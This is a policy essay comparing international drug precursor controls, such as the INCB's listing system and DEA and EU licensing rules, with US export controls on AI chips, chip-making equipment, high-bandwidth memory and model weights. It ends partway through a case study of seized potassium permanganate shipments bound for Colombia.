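# Drug precursor controls as a model for restricting AI chips, cloud computing and other AI inputs

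## What precursor controls are, and why they are compared with controls on AI inputs

Precursor controls are rules on the trade in chemicals that have ordinary lawful uses but that makers of illegal drugs also need. Their international basis is article 12 of the United Nations treaty against drug trafficking adopted in 1988 (the 1988 Convention). The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) monitors how governments carry out the article and helps them do so. By November 1999 the treaty had 153 member states, about 80 per cent of the world's countries, according to the INCB's *Precursors and chemicals frequently used in the illicit manufacture of narcotic drugs* (2000).

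Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced processors for training and running AI models. People who write about AI policy have looked for precedents in older controls on dangerous materials, usually those on uranium. Drug precursors resemble chips more closely than uranium does in one important respect, because they are everyday commercial goods that most people buy for legitimate purposes.

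### Why governments control the ingredient

Strictly speaking, a precursor becomes part of the drug molecule. An "essential chemical" is used to make the drug but does not become part of it (Giommoni, 2024, *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*). The treaty lists include both, and "precursor" commonly refers to both.

Potassium permanganate is an essential chemical. American waterworks use it to treat drinking water. According to figures published by the US International Trade Commission in 2021 and repeated in the market report *Potassium Permanganate Market Size and Share Outlook*, treating water from oil and gas wells accounts for 17 per cent of its use and cleaning air and gases for 11 per cent. Cocaine producers also want it, which makes it a dual-use input, meaning a good or service that most buyers use lawfully but a few use to cause harm. Diversion is the movement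 of a lawfully made or traded item to a buyer or use that the rules forbid. Traffickers divert chemicals from international trade and from domestic factories and distributors.

Police can pursue the drug itself, but everyone who handles it has reason to hide it. The chemicals used to make it start out in legal trade. A registered company makes the chemical, another ships it with customs papers, and a drug maker has to get it from one of them or from somebody who did. Governments can question those companies. According to Giommoni, an effective new control should lead producers to leave the business, switch to other chemicals or methods, or turn to smuggling and theft. Any of these is likely to interrupt production at least for a while, which makes the drug scarcer and more expensive, so users buy less of it.

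### From the list to the police

The first step in controlling a chemical is to list it. A state that thinks a chemical should be controlled, or the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) itself, notifies the UN Secretary-General and supplies its evidence, according to *International regulations*, a summary by the Spanish tax agency, Agencia Tributaria. Listed chemicals go into one of two tables, and the INCB's *Red List* (2025), now in its 23rd edition, helps officials identify them. The UN list includes very common substances such as acetone, toluene and sulphuric acid, as well as permanganate.

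The next control is licensing, which typically requires a firm to hold a registration or permit to make, import, export or distribute a listed chemical. Details differ because Article 12 leaves states to take the measures "they deem appropriate". Before a consignment leaves, the exporting state sends the importing state a pre-export notification naming the goods, the parties and the route. The importing state checks the buyer and can object. After a theft, a seizure or a stopped shipment, authorities share details of the incident so that others can recognise the same names and methods. Investigators then try to find out who was behind the order, though the INCB complained in its report for 1999 that governments did not often do this.

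When they do take it, the results can be good. In 1998 India told the INCB of a planned export of P-2-P, a listed precursor, to an importer in Germany, with Hungary as the final destination. The INCB knew from an earlier investigation that the German importer did not exist. It was too late to stop the shipment, so the INCB asked India to send the shipping details to the German authorities, who investigated with their counterparts in Austria, the Czech Republic and Hungary. In 1999 they uncovered a major amphetamine ring and a clandestine laboratory.

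### The inputs to AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". An AI chip is a processor built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Manufacturers package the chip with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly, and build the packages into servers. Data centres link thousands of these servers together. The most important equipment for making the chips is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits.

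Many developers own none of this and rent compute from a cloud provider. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls such remote access "a path of least resistance" for buyers whom the chip controls shut out. Finally, training turns data into model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The weights then become an input for anyone who wants to run or adapt the model, which takes far less hardware than training it did.

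US export controls have expanded from hardware to AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the controls of October 2022 and October 2023, which cover chip-making equipment and chips above set performance levels. A January 2025 framework added the weights of the most advanced closed models. The US government later rescinded the framework but kept the underlying legal authority. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required a licence before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person anywhere.

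The argument for controlling AI inputs resembles the one for controlling chemical precursors. Sastry and colleagues argue that regulators cannot reliably find every deployment of a model, because running a single copy takes relatively little compute and models are easy to share. Large-scale development is harder to hide. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governs the precursors of chemical weapons, as an existing example of controlling inputs where misuse would be severe.

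### Four properties, and how permanganate does on them

Compute, on their account, is the most governable input because it has four properties:

- Detectable: large-scale training needs thousands of chips in a data centre with a heavy power draw, and only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023.
- Excludable: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
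- Quantifiable: officials can count chips and compare their measured performance.
- Concentrated in supply: ASML alone makes EUV machines, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design, and in 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing at the most advanced sizes.

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the trained model that comes out, like this:

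| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Potassium permanganate does worse on this test than a data centre full of chips, and governments control it anyway.

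Officials cannot see from a distance how a precursor chemical is used. They can see trade records, but they can follow the whole trade only if the states along the route combine those records. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) took Operation Purple, a tracking programme that began in April 1999, as proof that this is feasible even for a commonly used chemical.

A supplier can exclude buyers only up to the point of sale, by refusing their orders. After that, chemicals are easier to regulate than chips in one respect, because they are consumed in use. A diverted chip keeps computing for years, and its holder can rent it to strangers. However, a drug maker who cannot get one chemical may be able to use another. Giommoni notes that the US government later had to regulate sodium permanganate, a substitute for potassium permanganate.

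Weighing permanganate is easier than comparing two generations of chips, but it is hard to determine how much of it a country legitimately needs. In 1998, Latin American states were importing substantial quantities, yet very few had told the INCB how much they imported or roughly how much their lawful users required. Colombia and Peru were only beginning to study the question. Anyone who tried to determine a country's legitimate need for AI chips would face the same lack of data.

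The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2023) has known of only one American manufacturer of the chemical since at least 1998, Carus in Illinois. But some American suppliers import it from India or China, so a buyer refused by one producer may still be able to get it from another. New producers also do not need anything like the EUV machine, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

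Compute's high ratings apply mainly to large clusters, however. A chip in transit may be no easier to detect than a drum of chemicals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that AI chips are easy to carry and are produced by the millions each year. Sastry and colleagues concede that chips emit no radiation that port detectors could pick up.

### Uranium, weapons chemicals and chips

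The comparison with chemicals predates the chip controls. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin, Clark and colleagues (2018) listed chemicals useful for weapons or explosives among the dual-use fields worth studying, along with biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology. They wanted to learn from both good and bad regulation.

As attention turned to hardware, uranium became a prominent model. Sastry and colleagues compared chip fabrication and AI training to uranium mining and enrichment, and drew on the nuclear practice of keeping careful records of who makes the material, where it goes and how its holders dispose of it. They were encouraged that some steps in chip production have a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. They also acknowledged that the comparison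 fails where knowledge is concerned, because knowing how a bomb works has often not been enough to build one, whereas leaked model weights would let a moderately skilled person skip the expensive training run.

Hardware needs can also shrink. CyberScoop's 2023 report *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* warned that controlling AI through chips would stop working if better algorithms let developers build the most advanced models without the best hardware.

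Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, group AI chips with fissile material and the precursors of chemical weapons. They borrow several trade controls from those materials: a licence for each sale, naming the recipient and any planned transfers; visits to check the end use; and verified disposal of dead chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a non-proliferation treaty for advanced chips, built on existing export controls.

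*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* takes the comparison with chemical controls furthest. It calls the Chemical Weapons Convention's focus on precursors "a strong analogy" for compute and uses it to argue for registering chip shipments and for surprise inspections. It also draws on a part of drug law other than precursor controls, using the annual production quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled substances as a model for capping chip output.

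However, weapon precursors and drug precursors pose different problems. A treaty against chemical weapons needs international inspectors because governments themselves may be cheating. The 1988 Convention targets traffickers, and the INCB works through national authorities.

Researchers disagree about how much can be concluded from any of these similarities. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear case. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that much of the analogy's usefulness does not depend on similarity, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. This is a fair defence of studying precedents, but it does not show that AI policy should copy them.

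Outside the journals, technology executives have argued over the comparison in a trade dispute about selling chips to China. In January 2026, as the US government moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors there, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that April, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the comparison with uranium as "a lousy analogy" and said China can make chips itself. When Patel countered that a leading Chinese chip had a half to a third of the H200's performance, Huang said the Chinese use twice as many.

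### Three aims that the comparison runs together

Amodei and Huang were arguing about how to deny an input to a rival state, which is the hardest of the three aims people have in mind when they compare chips with dangerous materials. A rival state has money, engineers and perhaps a chip industry, and its customs service will not help enforce the ban. The purpose of the ban can also be unclear. Defenders of the US controls say the controls deny adversaries the economy-wide benefits of widespread compute. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that logic sensible but adds that, if the fear is AI as a weapon, the controls are unlikely to keep it from an adversary.

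Huang's objection does not apply when controls are meant to keep an input from criminals or small groups rather than states. These groups cannot build a chip factory, and the importing country's government usually wants them stopped too. However, a small group may not need many chips if it can obtain someone else's model weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* separates the two aims in principle, proposing to deter rival states with the threat of sabotage and to restrict the capabilities of rogue actors. Yet its example of the smuggling that chip controls should stop is a facility in Singapore that reroutes licensed chips to China.

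A government may also want to know who holds how much of an input. Sastry and colleagues call this visibility, and a government can have it without denying anyone access. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies identify their customers as banks do, partly to warn officials of sudden advances in AI capabilities.

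Precursor control was built to keep chemicals from criminals. A pre-export notification is useful because the importing authority wants to know if the buyer is a sham. If the exporting country were trying to keep the goods from the importing government itself, the notification would only tip off the customer. To help prevent diversion to criminals, the system also gives governments some information about the trade. For 1998, 82 countries and territories reported their lawful trade in listed chemicals to the INCB, and 71 reported lawful uses and requirements. These figures are national totals and do not show who holds the chemicals or where. The chip registry in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would record the owner and location of every high-performance chip from the factory onwards, which is much more detail than the INCB requests about permanganate, one of the listed chemicals.

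## Deciding what to control: lists, thresholds and substitutes

Before governments can require licences, pre-export notifications or incident reports, they have to decide which goods these cover. Under the 1988 Convention, states list chemicals by name, one at a time. The US government instead defines controlled AI chips by their performance, so its rules also apply to future chips that meet the threshold. In both cases, suppliers have responded with products that fall just outside the definition.

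### How a chemical gets onto the list

The UN Secretary-General sends each notification, whether from a state or the INCB, to the other treaty members for comment. The INCB then decides whether the chemical meets two conditions: illicit drug makers use it frequently, and the drugs they make with it cause health or social problems serious enough to justify international action. The INCB also considers how widely lawful industry uses the chemical, and how easily lawful users and illicit drug makers could switch to something else.

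The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of 53 member states, makes the final decision. It must accept the INCB's assessment on scientific matters but can also weigh other factors. A listing needs the votes of two-thirds of the Commission's members and takes full effect 180 days after the Secretary-General communicates it to governments.

Norephedrine, a decongestant used in cold remedies and also a starting material for amphetamine, took 39 months to bring under control. The US government proposed listing it in August 1997. In 1998 the International Narcotics Control Board found that it passed both tests, but put off a recommendation for a year while it consulted governments, the World Health Organization and pharmaceutical industry associations about whether listing would make medicines harder to obtain. Two close relatives of norephedrine, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, had been on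 the list from the start, and the Board knew of no reports that this had made medicines containing them scarce. It recommended listing, the Commission agreed in March 2000, and the control took effect that November.

The last steps are slow even when nobody objects. On 19 March 2024 the Commission voted to add 18 chemicals, and the listing took effect on 3 December. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) also wants each new chemical to have its own number in the World Customs Organization's product codes, so that customs offices can record the trade properly. The INCB's *Precursors, chemicals and equipment* (2025) gives 2028 as the due date for the next edition of those codes. Until then, governments can adopt interim codes.

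By comparison, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of dual-use goods, filed a major chip rule on 16 November 2026, put it into force three days later and invited comments afterwards. A single government can act that fast because it does not need other governments to vote, but those governments have no duty to apply the same rule.

### Table I and Table II

Each listed chemical goes into Table I or Table II. The treaty applies the same controls to both tables, except that an importing state can require exporting states to send it a pre-export notification for Table I chemicals.

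Exporting states had no treaty duty to announce shipments of acetic anhydride or potassium permanganate because both were in Table II, even though traffickers preferred these two chemicals to any alternative. Acetic anhydride, which heroin makers need, was one of the original 12 controlled chemicals. Potassium permanganate was among ten added in 1992, after a notification by the United States. In 1998 the UN General Assembly asked states to announce shipments of both anyway.

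The International Narcotics Control Board used a year of voluntary notifications to argue for moving both chemicals to Table I. It concluded that officials and companies could cope with notifications even for common chemicals traded in large volumes, and that a binding duty would prevent more diversion. The Commission moved the chemicals in 2001. The trial had allowed the Board to answer the usual objection to controlling a dual-use input, which is the burden on lawful trade.

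### Chemicals designed to avoid the list

Because the treaty lists chemicals by name, illicit drug makers can look for an unlisted chemical that serves the same purpose. The INCB calls such a substitute a "designer precursor" if it is a close relative of a controlled chemical, made deliberately to evade the controls and usually without any recognised lawful use. Some are "masked" precursors, which disguise a controlled chemical in a form that a chemist can easily convert back.

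An unlisted substitute can differ only slightly from a listed chemical. In 2019 the Commission listed PMK glycidic acid, an ecstasy precursor, along with its methyl ester, a variant of the acid with a small carbon group attached. Other esters of the acid, with slightly different groups, stayed off the list. Five years later the Commission had to add seven of them.

The listing system now deals mainly with designer precursors. A timeline in the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB)'s *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) shows 28 chemicals listed from 2014 to 2024, and marks 22 of them as designer precursors with no known legitimate use. In its report for 2024, the INCB counted seizures of almost 56 tonnes of one family of designer precursors, enough to make about 15 tonnes of amphetamine or methamphetamine.

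In the year to 1 November 2024, authorities reported more than 500 incidents involving 147 chemicals through the International Narcotics Control Board's (INCB) Precursors Incident Communication System (PICS). According to the INCB, only 18 of those chemicals, or 12 per cent, were under international control.

The 88 per cent is a share of the kinds of chemical, not of the traffic, so a chemical that appears in one report counts as much as one that appears in fifty. The low share of listed chemicals does not prove that listing fails, since Giommoni expects an effective control to push some drug makers towards other chemicals. But an official who checks only the treaty list will not recognise most of the chemicals that investigators are finding.

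### Families of chemicals, a watch list and equipment

In 2024 the Commission tried to control substitute chemicals without waiting for each one to cause a crisis. Sixteen of the 18 chemicals it added came from two families of designer precursors. For one family it listed the parent acid and eight esters together, and for the other it added seven esters of an acid already on the list. The INCB knew of no lawful use or regular trade in any of the 16, so listing them barely affected legitimate industry.

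However, the families are still lists of names, and the treaty does not cover related chemicals that the Commission did not name. The INCB knows of about 50 countries that control at least one chemical the treaty does not.

The INCB also keeps a limited international special surveillance list of non-scheduled chemicals for which there is substantial evidence of use in drug making. The list dates from a 1996 resolution of the UN Economic and Social Council and now has a 2026 edition. Its "extended definitions" describe groups of derivatives as well as single substances, so it can cover a related chemical before anyone finds it in a laboratory. The INCB can also update the list without a vote in the Commission. Recent additions include cutting agents and precursors of nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids.

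The surveillance list is not binding. It comes with recommended steps for authorities and companies to prevent diversion, and exporting states can send voluntary notifications for chemicals on it. A factory that receives a suspicious order for a listed chemical can refuse it or call the police, but the treaty requires neither. The INCB gives its detailed list of chemical relatives and substitutes directly to national authorities, and others can get it only through them. This seems sensible, because a public list of working substitutes would also help traffickers.

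Equipment falls under article 13, which is much vaguer than article 12. States are to take the measures they consider appropriate to stop materials and equipment from being traded or diverted for making illegal drugs. The article has no tables and no system of notifications. The INCB has added its own monitoring list, and it is working with the World Customs Organization on separate codes for selected items. Makers of illegal drugs need equipment such as pressurised reaction vessels, made-to-order glassware and machines for pressing tablets. About 130 of the incidents reported through PICS in the year to November 2024 involved equipment.

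A reaction vessel is more like an AI chip than like potassium permanganate, because it lasts for many batches and can change hands many times. The drug treaty therefore offers the least guidance on the goods that most resemble chips.

### How the US rules measure a chip

The US list has an entry for AI chips, numbered 3A090, that names no product. It sets limits on two quantities, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

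TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a neural network. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from seeming more or less powerful just because of the format its maker advertises. For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800 in both formats. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest counts.

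The other quantity is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The area includes only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. Without a density limit, a designer could divide a powerful processor into several small ones, each with a low TPP, and a buyer could wire them together.

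For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the limits are:

| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Other chips, such as those in gaming cards, fall under the entry only at a TPP of 4,800 or more.

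Nvidia's H200 is well above the line. Its published peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, and its die measures 814 square millimetres:

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China, has a die of the same size but a peak of only 296 trillion operations:

TPP = 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368

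Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. It is high enough for the two rows that start at 1,600, but the chip's density is too low for either, so no row of the table covers it.

A laboratory can test a drum to establish which chemical is in it, but an exporter normally takes a chip's TPP from the highest speed its manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. A designer could exploit this to mislead the factory that makes its chips. BIS has tried to address the problem by requiring the factory to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. To do so, the factory can rely on figures from a designer that BIS has approved, or estimate the number of transistors from the area of the die and the manufacturing process. A packaged chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors can escape the presumption;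 the H100, which has the same processor as the H200, has 80 billion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that in November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways in which factories can overcome the presumption for designers it has neither approved nor authorised.

### Chips built to fit the limits

Under the first limits, set in October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached 4,800 on a measure much like today's TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but a link of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it followed with the H800, a version of the H100 with the link cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

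In October 2023 BIS replaced the old criteria with the present ones (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Link speed was no longer a criterion, so the A800 and H800 came under control. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS described the package as closing loopholes, and cites press reports that updates would come at least once a year.

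Nvidia also designed products to fit the new limits, including the H20 and a version of its RTX 4090 gaming card for China. That version has a TPP of about 4,700, compared with the original's 5,300 or so.

The A800 was the chip trade's equivalent of a designer precursor, because it kept all of the A100's computing performance and gave up a third of its link speed, which was enough to take it off the list. The H20 fits the comparison less well, because it has only 15 per cent of the H200's TPP. When a company sells a much weaker chip because the law forbids the stronger one, the law is achieving at least part of its purpose. The H20 also cannot be turned into an H200 the way a masked precursor can be converted back into the controlled chemical.

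The H20 was contentious because of its memory speed, which the limits did not measure. It can read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, against 4.8 for the H200. A chip running a trained language model often spends more time fetching the model's weights from memory than calculating with them, so an H20 can come much closer to an H200 at this work than their TPPs suggest. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the chip's memory and link speeds. The government did not change the table.

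BIS did add memory bandwidth to a later rule. Since January 2026, it has decided case by case on applications to sell chips to China, instead of presuming refusal, if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. After three years in which companies designed chips to stay within its thresholds, the government seems to have set the TPP limit to allow the MI325X.

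The November 2026 rule added a limit on whole data centres. It applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides a combined TPP of more than 12 million to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. About 760 H200s would reach that limit. Morrison Foerster lists no change to the limits for individual chips.

Those limits therefore still start from the 4,800 threshold set in 2022, while the best chips have become several times faster. The 1992 entry for potassium permanganate needs no revision because the molecule stays the same, but a fixed performance limit covers a larger share of the chip market every year, including chips that were once exceptional and are now ordinary. BIS has to keep deciding whether to raise the limit, and sellers can lobby at every revision.

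### Substitutes for a listed chip

The simplest substitute is a larger number of weaker chips. Measured by TPP alone, a buyer needs 6.7 H20s to match one H200. At their rated power, those H20s would draw nearly four times as much electricity, and they need more servers, more cabling and more data traffic between chips. Training is affected most, because chips working on one model have to keep exchanging results. For running models, where memory speed often limits performance, the buyer may need far fewer than 6.7. Drug makers have no real equivalent, because using more of an unsuitable chemical doesn't make it work.

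A regulator can respond by lowering the limit for each chip, which restricts more lawful buyers, or by counting the capacity of the whole cluster. The November 2026 limit counts total capacity, but only for items already on the list, so a data centre filled entirely with chips below the per-chip limit would not need a licence under it.

Chinese-made chips are another substitute, and US controls on finished chips do not stop China from making them. Huawei combined this substitute with the first one in 2025, when it began selling a system that links 384 of its own processors to make up for their lower individual performance. Cocaine producers also use a substitute for controlled imports, potassium permanganate made in illicit laboratories. The International Narcotics Control Board reports that this manufacture continues on a limited scale, and that most of the permanganate authorities seize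 comes from inside the country where they seize it. AI chips, unlike permanganate, are beyond what an illicit laboratory can make. To slow a country's switch to its own chips, a government has to control the inputs to chip-making.

A domestic industry also changes what the buyer wants. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, said China was "rejecting" the H200. Unlike a trafficker, who takes whatever he can get, a government may turn down a better foreign product to guarantee customers for its own factories. If it does, relaxing the American limits will not win those customers back.

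Better algorithms and downloadable models reduce the need for chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 limits. It managed this partly with software that made good use of the H800's slower links. The training run took an estimated 3 × 10^24 or so operations, using the standard rule of thumb based on the number of parameters in use at a time and the amount of training text. DeepSeek then published the weights, so anyone who downloads them can use the model without repeating the run.

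A chip list cannot control better algorithms or downloaded models, both of which reduce the number of chips a user needs. The nearest parallel in drug making would be a new method that needs less of a listed chemical, but the maker would still have to buy some for every batch. How much this matters depends on whom the controls are meant to stop. A state that wants to train the best models and serve them to millions of users still needs chips in bulk, even if better algorithms let it do more with each one. But a limit on data-centre chips will hardly affect a small group that is content with a downloaded model.

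### Equipment, memory, weights and data

Chip-making equipment suits listing best because the machines are large and expensive, few companies make them, and they need spare parts and servicing for years after the sale. The glassware and tablet presses covered by article 13 are different, because many firms supply them to all kinds of customers.

The US rules also depend on what a factory will make with a machine. They define "advanced-node" chips by physical features that an engineer can check. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), these include logic chips with non-planar transistors or a process of 16/14 nanometres or less, and flash memory with 128 layers or more. In December 2024 BIS expanded the equipment controls and added rules on foreign-made products (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025).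 Such rules extend US jurisdiction to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, which matters because several leading toolmakers are Dutch or Japanese.

Equipment has substitutes too. Chinese factories have made advanced chips without EUV machines by passing each wafer through older lithography machines several times. This costs more and produces more defective chips, but a list that covered only EUV machines would still leave a way to make advanced chips.

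High-bandwidth memory is almost as suitable. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have made most of the world's supply, and AI chips need a lot of it. US controls cover memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack moves 819 gigabytes per second from an area of just over 100 square millimetres, a density of about 7. This is so far above the limit that a supplier cannot avoid the controls by making a slightly slower version, the way Nvidia did by reducing the link speed of the A800.

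The limit on high-bandwidth memory does not apply to memory in the same package as a logic chip if the package's main function is processing. BIS does still count memory fixed to a simple control chip as memory. But an H20 carries 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and before April 2025 Nvidia could ship it to China without a licence. Drug regulators face a similar problem with cold remedies, because chemists can extract pseudoephedrine from the tablets. The INCB wants governments to control medicines that contain a listed chemical in the same way as the chemical itself. Applying that rule to chips would mean counting the memory in every package, whatever the package's main function.

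Model weights suit a list much less well, and the American attempt to list them did not last. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an entry for them, 4E091. King & Spalding noted that it excluded models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and all models with openly available weights. DeepSeek's V3 was excluded on both grounds, since its weights were open and its training used about a thirtieth of that number of operations. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework containing the entry, and the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally ended it.

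In the meantime, the US government had tried controlling the weights of specific models by name, with the letter on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department lifted those restrictions on 30 June 2026 after a review of the security concerns, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Both methods work only while one company holds the only copies of the weights and obeys the law. Once the weights are published or stolen, there is no seller left to regulate. A regulator using a threshold in training operations also has to get the number of operations from the developer, because it can't be read from the weights file. That number is a poor guide to what a model can do, since a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation.

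Data is the least suitable input to control. Most training text comes from the open web, where no supplier can refuse an order, and a gigabyte of it has no fixed value for training. Specialised data is a partial exception. Since April 2025, the US Justice Department has restricted sales of sensitive personal data to China and several other countries. The restrictions apply above a threshold for each type of data, such as human genome data on more than 100 Americans. They are possible because identifiable organisations hold the data and have not published it. The same approach could work for a dataset that only a few laboratories hold, such as measurements of how mutations change a dangerous virus, if governments listed it before the laboratories put it online.

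## Licensing sellers and buyers

Once a chemical or chip is listed, licensing rules determine who may sell it, who may buy it and what they must tell the government first. Under American and European chemical law, officials need a reason to block an order, whereas US officials normally refuse to license AI chip exports to China, and the exporter has to justify an exception.

### What American law asks of chemical companies

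The United States divides its controlled chemicals into two lists. List I is mostly precursors in the strict sense, such as ephedrine, and List II is mostly essential chemicals, such as acetone and potassium permanganate. Companies that distribute, import or export List I chemicals must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which can turn down an applicant with a drug conviction or poor safeguards against diversion. Companies that handle only List II chemicals do not have to register.

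Other duties apply to both lists. According to Giommoni, suppliers have had to keep records of their transactions since 1989, let inspectors see them, and report losses and questionable dealings. The statute names some signs of a questionable deal, including an extraordinary quantity and an uncommon method of payment or delivery. Most of these duties apply only above a threshold, which for permanganate is 55 kilograms a month for sales to an American customer and 500 kilograms for imports and exports.

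An importer or exporter must also notify the DEA at least 15 days before a shipment. The shipment does not need the agency's approval and can go ahead if officials do nothing. The DEA can waive the wait for a "regular customer", meaning a buyer with an established record, and can also withdraw that status. In 1996 it withdrew the status from every regular customer in Colombia at once, after the US president "decertified" the country for inadequate drug controls.

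The DEA can stop a shipment by issuing a suspension order on the ground that the chemical may be diverted. The company can demand a hearing, where the government bears the burden of proof but only has to show that diversion is a real possibility.

### Licences and declarations in the European Union

The European Union has one law for trade between its members, Regulation 273/2004, and another for trade with the rest of the world, Regulation 111/2005. Both sort chemicals into categories, with stricter rules for the riskier ones. For sales inside the EU, the main requirements are:

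| Category | Example | Seller needs | Buyer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ephedrine | Licence | Licence and signed declaration |
| 2A | Acetic anhydride | Registration | Registration and signed declaration |
| 2B | Potassium permanganate | Registration | Signed declaration |
| 3 | Acetone | Neither | Neither |

In the declaration, the customer states what it will use the chemical for. A regular buyer of a Category 2 chemical can sign one declaration for a year's orders if the seller has supplied it at least three times in the past 12 months, has no reason for suspicion, and sees nothing unusual in the quantities. Sellers of any listed chemical must report suspicious orders. Canada introduced a similar system in 2003. Giommoni notes that unlicensed dealers there had to complete an end-use declaration when they bought precursors above a set amount.

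A declaration depends on the customer's honesty, but it gives investigators a named person and a stated use to check. The EU does not require declarations for purchases of up to 100 kilograms of permanganate or 100 litres of acetic anhydride a year.

For exports of chemicals in the first two categories, the EU's Regulation 111/2005 requires an authorisation for each shipment. Officials normally have 15 working days to decide once the application is complete. They can refuse if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the details are false or that the chemical is going to an illegal drug maker. An EU exporter therefore needs approval before shipping, whereas an American exporter can ship after 15 days if officials haven't objected.

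### Fifty tonnes for Medellín

The DEA had to defend its use of the suspension power in *January 17, 1998 Shipment of 10,000 Kilograms of Potassium Permanganate* (2000). In November 1997, a ship carrying 20,000 kilograms of permanganate from Hong Kong to Colombia stopped at Long Beach, California. Another 20,000 kilograms reached Oakland in December, and 10,000 more in January. US customs officers seized all of it because nobody had given the DEA advance notice.

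The buyer was GMP Productos Químicos of Medellín, a distributor founded in 1938 and Colombia's largest importer of permanganate. It held a valid Colombian permit and the right import papers. Its president had recently served as a senior official in the regional government, where he supported the governor's campaign against drug trafficking. Eland, the Hong Kong company that arranged the sale, had sold GMP more than 200 tonnes of permanganate from 1996 to 1998.

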